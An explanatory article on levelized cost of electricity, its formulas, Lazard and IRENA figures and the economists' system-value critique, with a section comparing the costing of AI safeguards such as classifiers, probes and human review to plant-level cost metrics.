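# Levelized cost of electricity, its system-cost critique, and the costing of AI safeguards

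## What levelized cost measures and why it matters for AI safeguards

Levelized cost of electricity (LCOE) is the lifetime cost of building and running a power plant divided by the electricity it produces, with later years counting for less than early ones. It is measured in dollars per megawatt-hour. A megawatt-hour is what a one-megawatt plant produces in an hour at full power. Governments, investors and journalists use LCOE to compare wind farms with gas plants and reactors. Economists have objected for decades that this comparison leaves out the rest of the grid, so an LCOE figure can be correct for a plant and still mislead someone deciding what to add to a power system. The same objection may apply to the safeguards that AI developers put around their models, because researchers have begun to publish cost figures for them, often for one safeguard at a time.

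### The formula

Two versions of LCOE are in common use, one British and one American. The British government's version adds up costs and output year by year:

LCOE = [ Σ (Cₜ + Oₜ + Vₜ) / (1 + d)ᵗ ] ÷ [ Σ Eₜ / (1 + d)ᵗ ]

Both sums run over every year t of the plant's life, and the letters stand for the following:

- C is capital cost, the money that goes into building the plant and, at the end, taking it down.
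- O is fixed operating cost, such as salaries and scheduled maintenance, which stays the same however much the plant runs.
- V is variable operating cost, chiefly fuel.
- E is the electricity generated, in megawatt-hours.
- d is the discount rate, the yearly return that the people financing the plant require. At 8%, a bill of $108 due next year weighs as much as a bill of $100 today.

LCOE is the constant price, before inflation, at which a plant breaks even. The formula discounts electricity only because it discounts the revenue from selling that electricity; a megawatt-hour will be as useful in 2050 as it is today. Aldersey-Williams and Rubert found no derivation of the formula in print and supplied one in *Levelised cost of energy* (2019). Suppose the plant sells all its output at one constant price. Its discounted revenue is then that price times its discounted output. The plant earns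 its investors exactly the return d when discounted revenue equals discounted cost, and solving for the price gives the formula above.

The American version, from the National Renewable Energy Laboratory, works with one typical year:

LCOE = (CRF × capital cost + fixed operating cost) / (capacity factor × 8,760) + fuel + variable maintenance

Here the capital and fixed costs are per megawatt of plant, and 8,760 is the number of hours in a year. The capacity factor is the plant's actual yearly output as a share of what it would produce at full power all year. CRF, the capital recovery factor, is the share of the building cost that the plant must earn back each year to repay it with interest over n years, as with a mortgage.

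CRF = d(1 + d)ⁿ / ((1 + d)ⁿ − 1)

The British and American versions give the same result for a project with steady costs and output, all construction spending in the first year, financing that lasts as long as the plant, and no dismantling costs. The US Energy Information Administration's *Levelized Costs of New Generation Resources in the Annual Energy Outlook* (2026) also uses the one-year form, but replaces the CRF with a broader "fixed charge factor" that includes taxes and the interest that builds up during construction.

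### A wind farm worked through

The investment bank Lazard publishes a yearly comparison of power plants, *Levelized Cost of Energy+*. The appendix to the 2026 edition contains a sample calculation for a 300-megawatt onshore wind farm at the low end of the bank's cost range. The turbines cost $1,900 per kilowatt, or $570 million. Lenders put up 60% of that at 8% interest, and the owners put up the rest and expect a 12% yearly return after tax. At a capacity factor of 55%, the farm produces about 1.445 million megawatt-hours a year (300 megawatts × 0.55 × 8,760 hours). It has no fuel costs, and upkeep costs $7.4 million in the first year and rises by 2.25% a year.

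Lazard puts these numbers into a 30-year cash-flow model that includes loan payments and taxes, rather than directly into either formula. It then searches for the electricity price at which the owners earn exactly their 12%. That price is $36.7 per megawatt-hour, which brings in $53.0 million a year. In the first year, $30.4 million goes to the lenders and $7.4 million to upkeep. The remaining $15 million or so would be a low return on the owners' $228 million, but large tax write-offs in the first years make up the difference.

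The one-year formula gives a similar result, about $39 per megawatt-hour. The lenders' and owners' blended return is 7.7% after tax, which gives a capital recovery factor (CRF) of 8.6% over 30 years. Capital then costs $49.2 million a year and upkeep $7.4 million, and dividing the total by 1.445 million megawatt-hours gives the $39. The $2 difference comes from details the formula omits, such as tax write-offs and rising upkeep costs.

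Now change the discount rate and leave the turbines alone. At 4.2% the one-year formula gives about $28 for this wind farm, and at 10% about $47. Lazard runs the same test on its averages for whole technologies, in dollars per megawatt-hour:

| Cost of capital after tax | Onshore wind | Gas combined cycle | US nuclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.2% | 53 | 74 | 130 |
| 7.7% | 68 | 90 | 215 |
| 10.0% | 81 | 105 | 291 |

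The levelized cost of nuclear power more than doubles across the table, because a reactor's owners spend most of the money years before the first sale. The cost of a combined-cycle plant, which burns gas and then uses the exhaust heat to generate more power, rises less, since part of it is fuel bought as the plant runs. Much of any argument about whether reactors are expensive is therefore about interest rates.

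The capacity factor matters at least as much. Every cost of the sample wind farm is fixed, so it needs its $53.0 million a year whether the wind blows or not. Move it to a site with a capacity factor of 30% and output falls to 788,400 megawatt-hours, which pushes the price it needs to $67. (Lazard's most expensive onshore case, also at 30%, comes to $99, but that case has costlier turbines and upkeep too.)

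A wind farm's capacity factor depends mostly on the weather, while a gas plant's is a forecast of how often the grid will need the plant, which depends on demand and on what else people build. For combined-cycle gas plants, Lazard uses capacity factors from 90% down to 30%, and the LCOE rises from $51 to $129 across that range, though other inputs also differ between the two ends. So even the LCOE of a single plant can depend on a guess about the rest of the system.

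### Where the metric came from

LCOE came into use when American utilities were monopolies under cost-of-service regulation, in which a regulator set prices to cover a utility's costs plus an allowed return. The MIT economist Paul Joskow describes this history in his 2010 discussion paper, *Comparing the Costs of Intermittent and Dispatchable Electricity Generating Technologies*. There was no wholesale market to show what a new plant's output would sell for, so utilities needed a rule of thumb for choosing between plants that they could defend to the regulator. They forecast the revenue each plant would require in every year of its life, discounted those amounts to the present, converted the total into a constant yearly sum, and divided that by expected yearly output. They were supposed to choose the plant with the lowest result.

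*Electric Utility Planning and Regulation* (Kahn, 1991) compares a nuclear plant costing $2,000 per kilowatt with an oil plant costing half that, at the high interest rates of the early 1980s. Each kilowatt of capacity at either plant produces 5,000 kilowatt-hours a year, a capacity factor of 57%. Fixed charges come to $90.8 per megawatt-hour for nuclear and $45.4 for oil. Fuel, averaged over 30 years of expected price rises, adds $23 for nuclear and $91 for oil. The total is about $114 per megawatt-hour for nuclear and $136 for oil, so nuclear is cheaper despite its higher construction cost.

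Kahn calls the assumption of equal running hours one of the crucial limitations of the method. By his figures, the nuclear plant costs $227 more per kilowatt each year in fixed charges than the oil plant but saves $68 in fuel per megawatt-hour, so it is cheaper only if it runs more than about 3,340 hours a year, a capacity factor of 38%. A utility that wanted a plant for hot summer afternoons would therefore have bought the wrong one if it had chosen by levelized cost.

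In practice, utilities mostly avoided this problem by comparing similar plants. The candidates were dispatchable plants, which the grid operator could turn up or down when needed, and planners typically compared "base load" plants, which run through most of the year, with each other. Joskow points out that this practice relied on an unstated assumption that the plants deliver their power in much the same hours. If they do, a megawatt-hour from one is worth as much as a megawatt-hour from the other, and the cheaper plant is the better buy. Wind and solar farms are variable generators, whose output follows the weather, and Joskow's paper is best known for arguing that LCOE should never have been extended to them.

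Others had seen the difficulty much earlier, when the US government was working out what solar power would have to cost to compete. Carpenter and Tabors (1978), in *A Uniform Economic Valuation Methodology for Solar Photovoltaic Applications*, objected that the calculation treats one plant "independent of any other plants in the system". They thought this error could sometimes make solar look worse than it was. The sun tends to shine when demand is high, so a solar plant might replace more conventional capacity than its low capacity factor suggests.

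Flaim, Considine and colleagues (1981) argued more generally, in *Economic Assessments of Intermittent, Grid-Connected Solar Electric Technologies*, that comparing plants this way assumes every kilowatt-hour has equal value to the user. They also repeated conditions for a valid comparison from earlier work by Jordan, Marsh and Oplinger. The plants must be equally able to start, stop and follow demand, place the same burden on the system's reserves, and run at the same capacity factor throughout their lives. Jordan, Marsh and Oplinger conceded that no real pair of plants would strictly meet these conditions, but still thought the metric useful for a first look at reasonably similar technologies. That seems a fair reading of LCOE, which is an approximation that gets worse as the plants get less alike. Its main publishers say much the same today. Lazard warns that it is no "total system-cost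 analysis", and EIA lists wind and solar apart from dispatchable plants to discourage direct comparison.

### AI safeguards and their costs

A safeguard here is a measure that prevents, detects or blocks harmful behavior by an AI system or harmful use of it. The harm may start with a user who wants help making a weapon, or with the model, for instance when an agent working on someone's computer deletes files it was instructed to leave alone. Safeguards work in very different ways.

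A classifier is a second AI model, usually smaller than the main one, that checks a request before the main model answers it, or an answer before the user sees it. It scores how likely the text is to be harmful, and the system blocks anything that scores above a chosen threshold. A language model also computes large arrays of numbers as it processes text, called its internal activity. A probe is a small formula, often just a weighted sum, that checks these numbers for signs of a harmful request or a deceptive answer. The main model has to compute the numbers anyway, so a probe adds very little computation, much less than a classifier does. Rules are ordinary software limits, such as barring an agent from sending email outside the company or capping how many requests an account can make per hour. In human review, people read the cases that another safeguard has flagged and decide what to do.

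All of these safeguards let some harmful cases through, and the share they let through is the miss rate. Developers therefore put several around the same model, forming a stack, in the hope that one layer will catch what another misses. Cost is another reason for layering. A probe can check every request a popular service receives, while human reviewers can read only a tiny fraction, so it makes sense for a cheap layer to choose what they read.

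Safeguards have several kinds of drawbacks, measured in different units. Extra computing is the easiest to measure. Inference overhead is the extra computing a safeguard needs while the model is in use, as a share of the model's own, so a classifier that needs a tenth as much computing as the main model has an overhead of 10%. Users also wait longer if a classifier must finish running before the answer appears. A false refusal, in which the system blocks or refuses a harmless request, leaves the user without an answer and may lead them to stop using the developer's product. Human review adds salary costs.

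In a hypothetical service with a million requests a day, 100 of them harmful, a classifier that catches 90 of the harmful requests and wrongly blocks one in 200 harmless ones would block about 5,000 harmless requests a day. If the developer had people check each flagged request instead of blocking it, at two minutes each, the checks would take about 170 hours a day, which would require more than twenty full-time reviewers. Raising the classifier's threshold would reduce both the false refusals and the review time, but it would let more harmful requests through. A safeguard's cost, like a gas plant's LCOE, depends on a setting that someone has to choose, so a cost figure means little unless that setting is reported with it.

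In the proposed parallel with electricity, a safeguard corresponds to a power plant and the stack of safeguards to the grid. A stand-alone figure, meaning a cost or miss rate measured for one safeguard by itself, corresponds to LCOE. A buyer wants to know the marginal contribution, which is what the safeguard adds to a stack that already contains the others. On the grid, the two can diverge because wind farms in the same region tend to stop generating in the same hours, and because a new plant changes how the existing ones run. In a stack, they would diverge if several safeguards missed the same harmful requests, or if adding one changed the others' workload.

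## How levelized cost became the main argument for cheap clean energy

Utility planners used levelized cost to choose between similar plants. Since about 2009 it has also served, far more publicly, as the standard evidence that wind and solar power are cheap. Much of that evidence comes from Lazard, the investment bank behind the wind farm calculation above.

### Lazard's yearly figures

The bank developed its analysis in 2007, when the industry had no standard approach, according to Lazard's *Levelized Cost of Energy+ (LCOE+)* (2026), the web page that accompanies the current report. The series it now publishes starts with the third edition, from 2009. These are Lazard's averages for new plants in selected years, in dollars per megawatt-hour and without subsidies:

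| | 2009 | 2013 | 2015 | 2021 | 2023 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utility-scale solar | 359 | 98 | 64 | 36 | 60 | 58 | 69 |
| Onshore wind | 135 | 70 | 55 | 38 | 50 | 61 | 68 |
| Combined-cycle gas | 83 | 74 | 65 | 60 | 70 | 78 | 90 |

The average levelized cost of wind fell below that of gas in 2011. The average for utility-scale solar, meaning large farms that feed the grid rather than rooftop panels, did so in 2015, by $1 per megawatt-hour. Solar's cost kept falling until 2021, when it was 90% below its 2009 level. It has almost doubled since then, which Lazard attributes to higher capital costs, interest rates, tariffs and supply chains. Gas has also become more expensive, so wind and solar are still cheaper on average.

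"Average" here means the midpoint between the cheapest and the most expensive case that Lazard modeled. The solar average rose from $36 to $60 between 2021 and 2023 because the most expensive case rose from $41 to $96, even though the cheapest fell from $30 to $24. The ranges are therefore more informative than the midpoints. In July 2026 they were $40 to $98 for solar, $37 to $99 for onshore wind and $51 to $129 for combined-cycle gas, so the cheapest gas case costs about half as much per megawatt-hour as the most expensive solar case.

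The 2009 starting point is also higher than the figure the bank published at the time. Lazard's *Levelized Cost of Energy Analysis* (2009) put crystalline solar panels, the common kind, at $160 to $196 with US tax incentives and $262 to $320 without them. Measured from the midpoint of the range without incentives, the fall to 2026 is 76%, compared with the 81% that Lazard now quotes. Either fall is large, and faster than the bank had illustrated in 2009. One slide in that edition showed the levelized cost reaching about $84 by 2018 with tax incentives, assuming that the capital cost of solar would drop by 10% a year until 2012 and 5% a year after that. Lazard's average for 2018 was $43 without incentives.

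### From grid parity to headlines

Grid parity, the point at which a new source of electricity costs no more than power from the existing grid, was a goal for the solar industry. Lazard wrote in its 2009 edition that solar might approach grid parity without subsidies, but warned that this ignored issues such as whether a plant is dispatchable. Another slide compared the cost of solar with wholesale prices plus a delivery charge, between noon and 6 p.m. in the ten largest US metropolitan areas. This was a better test than most later ones, because a solar farm sells much of its power in those hours.

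Lazard kept printing such warnings. Its *Levelized Cost of Energy Analysis—Version 8.0*, from 2014, called some renewable technologies "cost-competitive" under some scenarios and added that this left out the cost of transmission and back-up plants. People repeated the numbers more than the warnings. The trade magazine Windpower Engineering reported the 2013 edition under a headline about the cost of wind power dropping 50% in four years. That figure matches Lazard's series but covers only the cost of the plant.

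The reports also reached officials. A US Energy Department filing on a planned transmission line for wind power includes a letter from the head of Lazard's power business, which enclosed version 8.0 of the report (Bilicic, 2015). Missouri's utility regulator has Lazard's *Levelized Cost of Energy Analysis—Version 12.0* in its files. The Danish parliament's climate committee received the 2024 edition, in which Lazard noted that its lowest-cost cases had become more expensive for the first time.

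By 2018 the figures had become part of general political argument. The Economist printed a chart of Lazard's data that March. A month later, *In search of a level playing field for electricity costs*, from the Toulouse School of Economics, described how politicians read such charts as confirmation that green policies were right and that fossil fuels were becoming obsolete.

In February 2019 two Democrats in the US Congress, Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and Ed Markey, introduced the Green New Deal resolution, whose goals included meeting all US power demand from clean, renewable and zero-emission sources. In *The Economic Thicket of Generating Cost Comparisons*, Power Magazine linked the Green New Deal to levelized costs, which it said had "bolstered the popular notion" that renewables were a better choice than nuclear or fossil plants. It quoted government projections for plants opening in 2022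 of $37 per megawatt-hour for onshore wind, $46.50 for solar, $48.30 for combined-cycle gas and $90.10 for nuclear. The link is the magazine's judgment, since climate change would have been reason enough for the resolution.

The International Renewable Energy Agency (IRENA), an intergovernmental body, makes the same kind of comparison for the whole world. In its July 2025 press release, *91% of New Renewable Projects Now Cheaper Than Fossil Fuels Alternatives* (2025), IRENA reported that new solar plants were on average 41% cheaper than the lowest-cost fossil alternative and that onshore wind was 53% cheaper. In the subtitle, it warned of mounting difficulties in connecting renewables to grids. Japan Beyond Coal, a campaign group, repeated the figures under a headline that wrongly gave the 53% to *offshore* wind. The error is large, because offshore wind costs more than twice as much as onshore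 wind, at $78 compared with $33 in IRENA's *Renewable power generation costs in 2025* (2026).

IRENA's latest average for solar is $44, far below Lazard's $69. Geography probably explains much of the gap. IRENA weights its average by the capacity that countries actually build, and China accounted for close to two-thirds of new solar in 2025, while Lazard models plants in the United States. In July 2026, IRENA again reported that more than 90% of new large-scale renewable capacity produced electricity at a lower cost than the cheapest new fossil plant, in an announcement that the trade magazine North American Clean Energy reprinted as *USD 480 Billion Fossil-Fuel Costs Avoided by Renewable Energy Boom in 2025*.

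Levelized cost suited all these users because it reduces a power plant's cost to one number in a familiar unit, and anyone can look up new estimates for free each year. Lazard also keeps its main financing terms the same across editions and technologies, so readers can follow a trend without adjusting for changes in interest rates. By contrast, estimating the cost of a whole grid takes a model with hourly demand and weather, the answer differs by region, and few reporters could check it on a deadline.

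In an auction, a government offers long-term contracts, developers bid a price per megawatt-hour, and the lowest bids win. Because LCOE is a plant's break-even price, ranking the bids is close to ranking the plants by LCOE. If the contract pays the same price at every hour, a developer has little reason to care when the plant generates electricity.

### The incentive to choose flattering inputs

Most people who publish a levelized cost have a stake in the result. Power Magazine observed that advocates of every technology say theirs is the cheapest, and they can choose inputs to the formula that support the claim. The capacity factor is an obvious input to overstate. Nearly all the costs of a wind farm, a solar farm or a reactor are fixed, so assuming 10% more output lowers the LCOE by about 9%. Nobody can prove the assumption wrong until the plant has run for some years.

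Lazard's cheapest cases assume a capacity factor of 55% for wind and 30% for solar. Elsewhere in the same report, Lazard uses typical capacity factors for six US grid regions, which run from 27% to 37% for wind and from 18% to 27% for solar. With those values and mid-range costs, wind comes to between $67 and $94 and solar to between $59 and $86. The $37 and $40 at the bottom of the published ranges are therefore for excellent sites with the cheapest equipment. The low figure for gas, $51, likewise assumes a plant that runs at 90% of capacity, so comparing the low ends of the ranges means comparing best cases for all three.

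A government agency's assumptions can also produce odd results. In the main case of its 2026 projections, EIA lists a combined-cycle gas plant at $77 and the same type of plant with carbon capture at $58, although the capture equipment costs extra. The plant with capture earns a tax credit, while EIA assumes that a 2024 emissions rule will hold the plant without it to a capacity factor of 40%. In a second case without that rule, the ordinary plant's cost falls by more than a quarter, to about $56, because EIA assumes it runs more.

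Critics of renewables also have to pick inputs. In 2025 the think tank Ember estimated that solar panels and batteries could supply a constant gigawatt to Las Vegas in 97% of hours for $104 per megawatt-hour. Michael Cembalest, chairman of market and investment strategy at J.P. Morgan's asset management arm, reworked the estimate in *Fighting Words* (2026). He added a gas plant to fill the gaps and got $108 using mostly Ember's assumptions, but about $210 using his own. Ember had priced solar equipment at $436 per kilowatt, a worldwide figure based heavily on Chinese projects, while Cembalest used $923 plus 21% for indirect costs. His figure is surely the better one for Nevada, but he also raised the prices of batteries and the gas plant. The difference between his two results shows that a calculation covering the whole supply is no less sensitive to its inputs than a levelized cost.

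### The dispute over the metric

Economists, including Joskow at MIT, were the first to object. Severin Borenstein of the University of California, Berkeley, told Power Magazine that the metric "is useful as a starting point, but is widely abused". He pointed out that a car costs much more than a bicycle, but that this doesn't mean everyone should buy bicycles.

J.P. Morgan's analysts have criticized the use of LCOE for renewables to investors for years. Scientific American's *Deep De-Carbonization Would Increase Electricity Costs 20–90 Percent, Says J.P. Morgan* covered one of their earlier reports. The article introduces LCOE as "an apples-to-apples way of comparing electricity generating technologies", then reports the bank's conclusion that it becomes less and less meaningful for renewables. Cembalest calls LCOE for wind and solar "the cocktail napkin of energy math". Lazard has since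 added an estimate of back-up costs to its reports, but Cembalest considers it belated and too low.

The Clean Air Task Force, an environmental group that supports clean energy, joined the critics in June 2025. In *Policymakers and industry need to move beyond LCOE* (2025), it says that levelized cost covers only a small part of what customers pay for, because bills also include storage, transmission and distribution. The group argues that a plant with a higher LCOE can lower the cost of the whole system, for instance by reducing the need for wind and solar farms and power lines. It has an interest in this argument because it promotes nuclear power, advanced geothermal plants and carbon capture, and ranking by LCOE tends to make nuclear power look very expensive.

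Defenders of the metric answer that it recorded a real decline in costs. In pv magazine's *U.S. solar LCOE on the rise, says Lazard* (2026), Samuel Scroggins, who runs Lazard's renewables group, said in July 2026 that yearly movements matter less than the long decline. He said the bank leaves out transmission, land, substations and permits because these costs depend so much on the site. He conceded that including them could make wind, which needs more land, more expensive than solar in some places.

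*Intermittent versus Dispatchable Power Sources* (Glenk and Reichelstein, 2021) offers better support for the defense because it combined costs with market revenue in California and Texas. It found that wind and solar became substantially more competitive between 2012 and 2019, mainly because their lifetime costs fell. In California, those gains far outweighed the revenue that solar farms lost by selling at the same time. A metric that tracked only costs would therefore have correctly shown wind and solar becoming more competitive in those years.

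The critics mostly accept this. Clean Air Task Force's *Five reasons why power system strategies need more than LCOE* (2025) says levelized cost has "an important role in tracking technology cost trends" and in decisions about single projects. Toulouse School of Economics considers it useful for comparing technologies that generate at identical times, such as two kinds of solar panel. The popular story was right about falling plant costs but went wrong where people drew conclusions about things the figures do not cover.

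Scientific American's *Wind and Solar Energy Are Cheaper Than Electricity from Fossil-Fuel Plants* appeared in 2025, while Republicans in Congress were trying to end tax credits for wind and solar. The headline doesn't limit the comparison to new plants, but the article gives Lazard's ranges for that year as $37 to $86 per megawatt-hour for a new wind farm, $38 to $78 for a new solar farm and $24 to $39 for a gas plant that is already running. Wind or solar may well be the cheapest to build for a country that needs more power plants, but replacing a working gas plant with them would often raise the cost per megawatt-hour, at least before counting the cost of pollution.

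Inferring the cost of a whole electricity supply from the cost of individual plants is a larger leap. IRENA's 91% is the share of new renewable projects that were each cheaper than a fossil-fuel plant, and such comparisons can't be added up to give the cost of supplying electricity reliably all year. Lazard itself says that LCOE doesn't show the best mix of plants.

Toulouse School of Economics thought the French budget exposed the gap, and asked why French consumers were paying €2.9 billion to solar producers and €1.5 billion to wind farm owners in 2018 if wind and solar were so cheap. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because some of that money went to plants built when solar cost several times as much. A clearer example is EIA's main projection for 2031, which gives wind and solar nearly the same average levelized cost, even though EIA's model of the US grid adds a good deal of wind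 that year and almost no solar.

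## Why equal levelized costs can hide unequal value

EIA suggests that its model adds more wind than solar, despite their similar levelized costs, because wind power is worth more to the grid in some regions. Electricity is expensive to store, so its price changes from hour to hour, and two plants with the same cost per megawatt-hour can earn very different amounts if they generate at different times. Joskow based his case against levelized cost on this point in the 2011 revision of his paper.

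### Joskow's example

Joskow notes that the highest and lowest hourly prices in a typical year can differ by up to four orders of magnitude, counting payments to plants for being available at critical peaks. A plant that can't deliver in the few very expensive hours misses much of the revenue that repays investors.

In his example, electricity sells for $90 per megawatt-hour during 3,000 peak hours a year and for $40 during the other 5,760. An investor can add one megawatt of either of two kinds of plant, and that is too little capacity to change the prices.

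The dispatchable plant resembles a nuclear reactor. It costs $300,000 a year in capital and fixed upkeep, plus $20 for each megawatt-hour it generates. It is down for maintenance 10% of the time, always in off-peak hours, so it produces 7,884 megawatt-hours a year at an LCOE of $58.1 per megawatt-hour. The wind plant costs $150,000 a year, with no additional cost per megawatt-hour. At a capacity factor of 30%, it produces 2,628 megawatt-hours a year at an LCOE of $57.1.

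By levelized cost, wind is a dollar cheaper. Joskow then works out what each plant would earn in a year, with three different assumptions about when the wind blows:

| | Peak output (MWh) | Off-peak output (MWh) | Revenue | Cost | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dispatchable plant | 3,000 | 4,884 | $465,360 | $457,680 | $7,680 |
| Wind, off-peak only | 0 | 2,628 | $105,120 | $150,000 | −$44,880 |
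| Wind, partly at peak | 500 | 2,128 | $130,120 | $150,000 | −$19,880 |
| Wind, peak only | 2,628 | 0 | $236,520 | $150,000 | $86,520 |

Joskow admits that the off-peak case is extreme, but he thinks it is not wildly different from wind power in California. The middle case roughly matches New York, where wind farms ran at 14% to 23% of capacity on summer afternoons between 2007 and 2009. The peak-only case is more plausible for solar, though he warns that prices may peak after sunlight has begun to weaken.

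The wind plant's LCOE is $57.1 in all three cases, but its yearly profit varies by $131,400, nearly as much as its yearly cost. It breaks even if about 34% of its output falls in peak hours. Peak hours also make up about 34% of the year, so a wind plant with evenly spread output would just cover its costs.

For Joskow, a comparison of levelized costs is valid only if the plants have the same output profile, meaning that they produce in the same hours and in the same proportions. Utility planners took this condition for granted. Base load plants come close to meeting it, but two wind farms in different places may not, and a gas turbine built to meet peak demand doesn't. Joskow notes that a turbine with an LCOE of $250 isn't necessarily expensive if it can run whenever the price is above $250.

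He proposes evaluating a power plant as a private investor would, by forecasting its revenue as well as its costs. He would also change the auctions for renewable power. Developers would sell their electricity at market prices and bid for the subsidy they need on top, so a project that generates when prices are high could bid lower. This leaves the price forecasts to investors, who have to make them anyway and lose money if the forecasts are wrong. The calculation leaves out integration costs, the extra costs that a generator's variability causes elsewhere in the power system.

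### How value falls as wind and solar grow

A national fleet of solar farms changes the price of electricity, though a single megawatt doesn't. Grid operators generally call on the plants with the lowest running costs first, then add more expensive ones until supply meets demand. The most expensive plant they need sets the price for everyone. Wind and solar farms cost almost nothing to run, so at noon on a sunny day they displace the costliest gas plants, and a cheaper plant sets the price. The solar farms in a region all sell at that lower price because they generate at the same time. Economists call this the merit-order effect, and it grows with each farm added to the grid.

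The value factor measures the result. It is the average price a technology earns, divided by the average price over all hours:

Value factor = (Σ pₜgₜ / Σ gₜ) ÷ (Σ pₜ / T)

Here p is the price in hour t, g is the technology's output in that hour, and T is the number of hours. A plant with constant output has a value factor of 1. In Joskow's example the average price over the year is $57.1, so the wind plant's value factor is 0.70 if it runs only off-peak, 0.87 in the middle case and 1.58 if it runs only at peak.

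In *The Market Value of Variable Renewables* (2013), the energy economist Lion Hirth estimated how far the factor falls as wind and solar expand. He combined a review of earlier studies, price records from several European countries and a model of the power system.

German solar had a value factor of 1.33 in 2006, when it met 0.4% of demand, because the sun shone when people used the most power. By 2012 solar met 4.5% of demand and its value factor had fallen to 1.05. Over the same period, summer noon prices fell from 80% above the daily average to about 15% above it. In a follow-up paper on solar, Hirth put the value factor at 0.98 once solar's share reached 4.7%.

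Hirth ran a regression on 30 yearly observations of wind power. In countries where most plants burn fuel or are nuclear, wind's value factor was about 1.6 points lower for each additional percentage point of market share. It was only about a quarter of a point lower in countries with large hydroelectric reservoirs, which can hold back water when the wind blows. Hirth warned that the sample was small and that its wind shares were still low.

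He therefore used the model to look at higher shares. It finds the cheapest way to meet demand in every hour of a year across northwestern Europe by selecting which plants to run, build or close. With today's plants as the starting point, wind's value factor fell from 1.1 to about 0.5 as its share rose to 30%. At that share, more than a quarter of wind power sold at a price of zero. When Hirth let the model select all the other plants from scratch, the factor at 30% was 0.65, because the new mix had fewer plants meant to run around the clock. His overall estimate for wind at that share, allowing for different fuel prices and policies, was 0.5 to 0.8. Solar's value factor fell to about 0.5 at a share of only 15%, because its output is concentrated in fewer hours.

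Germany has now reached both shares. Solar produced 74.1 of the country's 437.6 terawatt-hours in 2025, or 17%, according to the German grid regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur (2026), and wind produced 30%. The prices that solar earned, converted to euros per megawatt-hour, come from Horn (2025), in *Auswertung der Monatsmarktwerte*, for the years to 2024, and from the grid operators' *Market value overview* for 2025:

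| | Average price, all hours | Average price earned by solar | Value factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 30.5 | 24.6 | 0.81 |
| 2021 | 96.9 | 75.5 | 0.78 |
| 2022 | 235.5 | 223.1 | 0.95 |
| 2023 | 95.2 | 72.0 | 0.76 |
| 2024 | 79.5 | 46.2 | 0.58 |
| 2025 | 89.3 | 45.1 | 0.50 |

The factor fell every year except 2022, when European gas prices peaked in August and made electricity expensive in a sunny month. In 2025 it almost exactly matched the estimate from Hirth's model twelve years earlier.

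His estimate for wind was too pessimistic, at least for Germany. In 2025, onshore wind had a value factor of 0.83 and offshore wind 0.90, both above his range. This may be partly because he assumed equal wind shares in all the countries he modeled, which leaves little room to export a surplus. He also left out hydroelectric reservoirs and customers who shift their demand, which he said probably made his values too low.

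Joskow thought in 2011 that levelized cost made wind look too good compared with solar, because solar farms sold their power during the day, when prices were higher. In Germany, levelized cost now makes solar look too good compared with wind, because a megawatt-hour of solar earned €45 in 2025, while one of onshore wind earned €74.

Yearly averages also hide large swings between months. In April 2026 German solar earned €13 per megawatt-hour while the average price was €79, a ratio of 17%, according to the solar energy association DGS (2026). Prices were below zero for 123 hours that month, so sellers paid buyers to take the power. By July the ratio was back at 50%, DGS reported.

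None of this proves that Germany has built too much solar, because a solar farm whose costs have halved can cover them with half the revenue. Glenk and Reichelstein found that solar costs in California fell by more than revenue did between 2012 and 2019. But LCOE measures only costs, so it doesn't show the fall in revenue.

### Levelized avoided cost

One slide in EIA's 2026 report has the heading "Direct comparisons of LCOE or LCOS across technologies are misleading" as a way to judge competitiveness. (LCOS is the equivalent figure for batteries and other storage.) The agency's answer is to publish a second number beside LCOE, the levelized avoided cost of electricity, or LACE. This is the average revenue per megawatt-hour that a new plant could earn, which EIA uses as a proxy for what the grid saves by having it:

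LACE = (energy revenue + capacity revenue + spinning reserve revenue + renewable mandate revenue − intermittency limit cost) / generating hours

EIA illustrates the method with one megawatt of wind capacity that costs $220,000 a year and generates 2,628 megawatt-hours a year, which gives an LCOE of $84 per megawatt-hour.

Most of the revenue comes from selling energy. EIA's model projects a price for each of nine periods of the year: peak, intermediate and off-peak hours in summer, in winter, and in spring and fall together. In the 1,435 intermediate summer hours, for example, the price is $90 and the turbine runs at 30% of capacity, so it earns $38,745. Over all nine periods it earns $193,552.

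Plants earn capacity revenue for helping to meet peak demand. In this region, a megawatt that fully counts toward reliability earns $60,000 a year. EIA counts only 15% of the wind turbine's capacity, so the turbine earns $9,000 per megawatt, while a gas plant would earn the full $60,000.

A gas plant can earn money by serving as a spinning reserve, which means that it is already running and can quickly raise its output. Wind forecasts are uncertain, so EIA assumes that the grid needs extra reserves equal to 25% of the wind plant's generation and deducts $2,429 for them.

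The last two terms are zero in this example. A plant earns renewable mandate revenue by helping a region meet a state's required share of renewable power. The intermittency limit cost applies only where wind and solar have reached 85% of a region's generation, the most that EIA's model allows.

The total is $200,123, or $76 per megawatt-hour. The ratio of value to cost is about 0.9, so the turbine would lose roughly $8 on every megawatt-hour. If the ratio were above 1, the model would normally keep adding wind farms until their value fell to their cost. EIA expects this decline in value to affect solar in particular, as solar farms that generate at similar hours fill up a region. The ratio applies to the next plant built, so a technology with a ratio of 1 may already supply a large part of a region's power.

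A LACE figure is only as accurate as the projected prices used to calculate it. When EIA assumes that gas is scarce, a gas plant's levelized cost rises, but electricity prices rise too, which raises the plant's LACE. When EIA assumes the repeal of the emissions rule that limits how much new gas plants run, both the levelized cost and the LACE fall. The plant generates more, so the same yearly capacity payment is spread over more megawatt-hours.

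With only nine periods, a model also gives a windy evening and a calm one the same price, although wind farms sell most of their power on the windy one. Hirth's review includes a 2011 study by Valenzuela and Wang in which increasing the number of time steps from 16 to 16,000 cut the estimated value factor of wind from 1.4 to 1.05. EIA's values for wind and solar may be too high for the same reason. The agency says it capped wind and solar at 85% because the model lacks the detail to represent a grid with more of them.

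### Value-adjusted LCOE

The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body, folds cost and value into one number, the value-adjusted LCOE or VALCOE. It introduced the measure in its *World Energy Outlook 2018*, with estimates for the United States, China, India and the European Union, according to a report published by Japan's economy ministry, METI. The IEA starts from LCOE and adjusts it for the value of a plant's energy, capacity and flexibility. A glossary entry from a Japanese vehicle organization, LEVO's *VALCOE〈Value-adjusted levelised cost of electricity〉*, describes the adjustment as the average value in the market minus the plant's own value. Written out, with every term in dollars per megawatt-hour:

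VALCOE = LCOE + (average energy value − plant's energy value) + (average capacity value − plant's capacity value) + (average flexibility value − plant's flexibility value)

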